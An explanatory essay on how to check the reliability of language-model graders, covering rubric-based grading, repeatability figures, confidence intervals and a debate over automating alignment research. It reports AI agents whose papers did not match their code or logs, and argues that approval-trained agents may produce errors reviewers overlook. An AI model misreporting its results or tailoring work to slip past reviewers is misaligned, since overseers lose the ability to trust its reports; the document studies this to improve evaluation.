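Software can do the parts of this work that are the same for every grader. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, released a free tool through RAND, an American research organisation. It takes a model and a rubric, then generates and runs tests to find situations where the grader becomes unreliable. Such tests can reveal sensitivity to irrelevant changes with little effort, but they can't show how a qualified person would have judged a team's own documents.

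Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google published a three-part method for auditing graders in October 2026. A team first measures how much the scores vary when the grader scores the same text again. It then measures the grader's agreement with human experts, correcting for chance agreement. Finally, it uses several graders, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two different models grade the same text, and watches for growing disagreement.

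The first two parts match the evidence on repeatability and kappa. The third is useful as a warning of problems but is a poor substitute for experts, because models can share a bias, as the three models in the British psychology study did.

### Splitting technical work into small criteria

An expert may need days to judge a long technical report, and two experts may disagree about it. Splitting the judgment into small questions makes each one easier to answer and check. *PaperBench* (2025), an early example, tested whether AI agents could reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. It graded their attempts against rubrics that its developers had written with the papers' authors. Graders could compare each attempt with the published result.

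*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. A model drafted rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists corrected the drafts. One rubric covers the scientific goals and required files, and the other covers integrity, with questions such as whether the reported numbers match the experiment's logs.

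Nine AI agents wrote 135 follow-up papers. The grader, GPT-6-Astra, could inspect the code and logs as well as each paper. None of the 135 met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper did not match its code.

To test the grader, the researchers gave each original paper's author three AI-written follow-ups to the paper, without revealing which agent had produced them. They split the authors' comments into individual points and checked whether the rubric covered each point and whether the grader agreed with it.

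| Question to the scientist | Points made | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and grader agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Is it as good as the original paper? | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The grader always agreed with the scientists on what they had specified in advance, but only about half the time on overall quality. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, while the grader found a long list of comparisons with earlier methods and rated the discussion as substantive. Even the perfect score is limited evidence of reliability, because the test starts from the scientists' criticisms. It reveals little about how often the grader faults work that a scientist would accept, and a grader that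 failed everything could do well on it.

A second test measured repeatability. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times.

| Share with the same result in all four runs | GPT-6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single question about goals and files | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Single question about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Pass or fail on integrity as a whole | 86.5% | 69.2% |
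| Overall grade of the submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more repeatable than GPT-6-Astra on single questions but much less repeatable on whole submissions. A submission passes only if it passes every question, so a changed answer affects the overall result only if the submission passes all the other questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-6-Astra's changed answers were more often on submissions that were failing anyway.

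The more criteria a rubric has, the less likely a rerun is to reproduce every answer. If each of 50 criteria gets the same answer on a rerun 98% of the time, and the changes are independent, all 50 answers repeat only 36% of the time (0.98^50). For all 50 to repeat 90% of the time, each would have to repeat 99.8% of the time. Real changes tend to cluster in difficult documents, so more documents keep all 50 answers than this calculation predicts, but some still change.

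Mistakes add up as they do in the safety gate with 100 tests. If the grader answers each question correctly 98% of the time, a flawless paper will usually fail. Allowing five failures gives it a 99.9% chance of passing, and *Into the Unknown* also reports results with a 90% threshold. But then a paper with one invented result could also pass. A sensible compromise is to keep a short list of faults that each fail a paper outright, grade those several times or send them to a person, and add up the rest.

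Smaller questions are not always easier to grade. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, checked its grader against a reference built from other models' verdicts. The grader matched the reference on 97.1% of final answers but only 86.6% of checklist steps. A step may be partly complete or only implied, whereas a final answer is either right or wrong.

### What a team without a checking system can't see

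Many teams don't regularly check their grader's accuracy. Someone reads a few of the grader's outputs, adjusts the prompt until they look right, runs the grader once on everything and reports the average. The resulting grader may be good, but the team has no way of knowing whether it is.

| Error | Why the team misses it | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change on a rerun | It ran the grader once | Grade 100 documents again |
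| Verdicts that depend on the wording | It reports one prompt | Try a second wording with the same meaning |
| Overfitting to the outputs it read | It tuned and tested on the same ones | Label documents that played no part in tuning |
| Bad documents that pass | People tend to read the failures | Read a random sample of passes |
| Rare failures | A few outputs seldom contain one | Plant known faults in good documents |
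| A change in the model's harshness | It has no earlier grades to compare | Keep a fixed set of documents and regrade it |

A grader can agree with human labels on nearly every response and still miss every error. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a grader's labels with the authors' labels on 105 responses, and they matched on 102. The grader had labeled every response faithful, so it missed all three that the authors considered inaccurate.

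Even a small check after the fact can reveal a large bias. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a chat-based exam in which the grader gave its top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. When Claude Fable 5 regraded the transcripts without seeing those grades, it gave the top grade to two. GPT-5.2, the model that had given the original grades, produced results close to Claude Fable 5's when it regraded the transcripts in the same way, so the grading method had caused the difference. The two authors then regraded ten cases by hand. The original grader was at the lenient end, but the authors also differed from each other, so the ten cases could not establish how strict the grading should be.

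A team that can't check its grades fully can still report the limits of its checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code samples, that a model labelled the other 39, and that each pass rate comes from one run. Readers can then give less weight to the agreement figures, which mostly compare one model with another.

### What 50 expert labels buy

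Suppose a small team labels 50 random documents and the grader agrees with the team on 40. The observed agreement is 80%, but another 50 documents would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives the range of true agreement rates compatible with the result. Its centre is (40 + 1.92) / (50 + 3.84), or 78%, and it extends 11 points either way, from 67% to 89%.

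That interval is narrow enough to rule out both a grader that guesses on a balanced set of documents and one that is right 95% of the time. It is too wide to distinguish a grader that experts would find mediocre from one that agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. With 200 labels and the same 80% agreement, the interval shrinks to between 74% and 85%.

Error rates are harder to estimate precisely, because each depends on only some of the labels. If 20 of the 50 documents are bad and the grader rejects 12 of them, its specificity is 60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%. Correcting a pass rate with such a rough figure could easily make it less accurate. The team would do better to report the experts' pass rate with its interval, or to use PPI++.

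Fifty labels are more informative about a narrower question, such as what share of passed documents are bad. If experts read 50 random passes and find no bad document, that share is probably below 6%. This may be the best use of a limited budget for a team that mainly fears wrong approvals.

### When experts can't supply the right answer

All these methods assume the expert's label is correct. If experts share a mistaken belief, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's results towards the experts' mistake.

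In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute base a warning about AI research on this problem. They examine the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Under the plan, each generation of agents would help to show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the resulting safety assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

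Their argument is mainly about tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding how well a laboratory test predicts a future system's behaviour. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that people accept, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, or produce more work than people can read carefully.

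Combining the results creates a second problem. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million, but if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Grading each paper separately, however accurately, would not reveal this shared risk. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions.

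In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't count on this, because a mistake may not come to light until a dangerous system has been released.

Splitting the work into smaller questions helps only partly, in their view. Some of the smaller questions still require judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a real one. Someone also has to combine the answers while allowing for what they have in common, which existing methods do not handle well. *Into the Unknown* fits the first point, since its grader did well on conditions that scientists had written down and poorly on overall quality.

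The main counterarguments predate the paper. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, wrote that people don't need to solve the whole problem themselves, only to build an automated researcher good enough to help with it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argued that much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though he accepted that some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of the important work can be checked.

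Current evidence supports part of each view. Many faults in *Into the Unknown* were easy to confirm once a grader compared a paper with its code and logs, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They claim that errors will become harder to find as agents take on harder work, but nobody has tested this directly. They propose experiments on questions that a specialist can answer but a non-specialist can't. Non-specialists would judge the agents' work with various kinds of help, such as having the work split into parts. Comparing their verdicts with the specialist's answer would show which kinds of help led to the right verdict.
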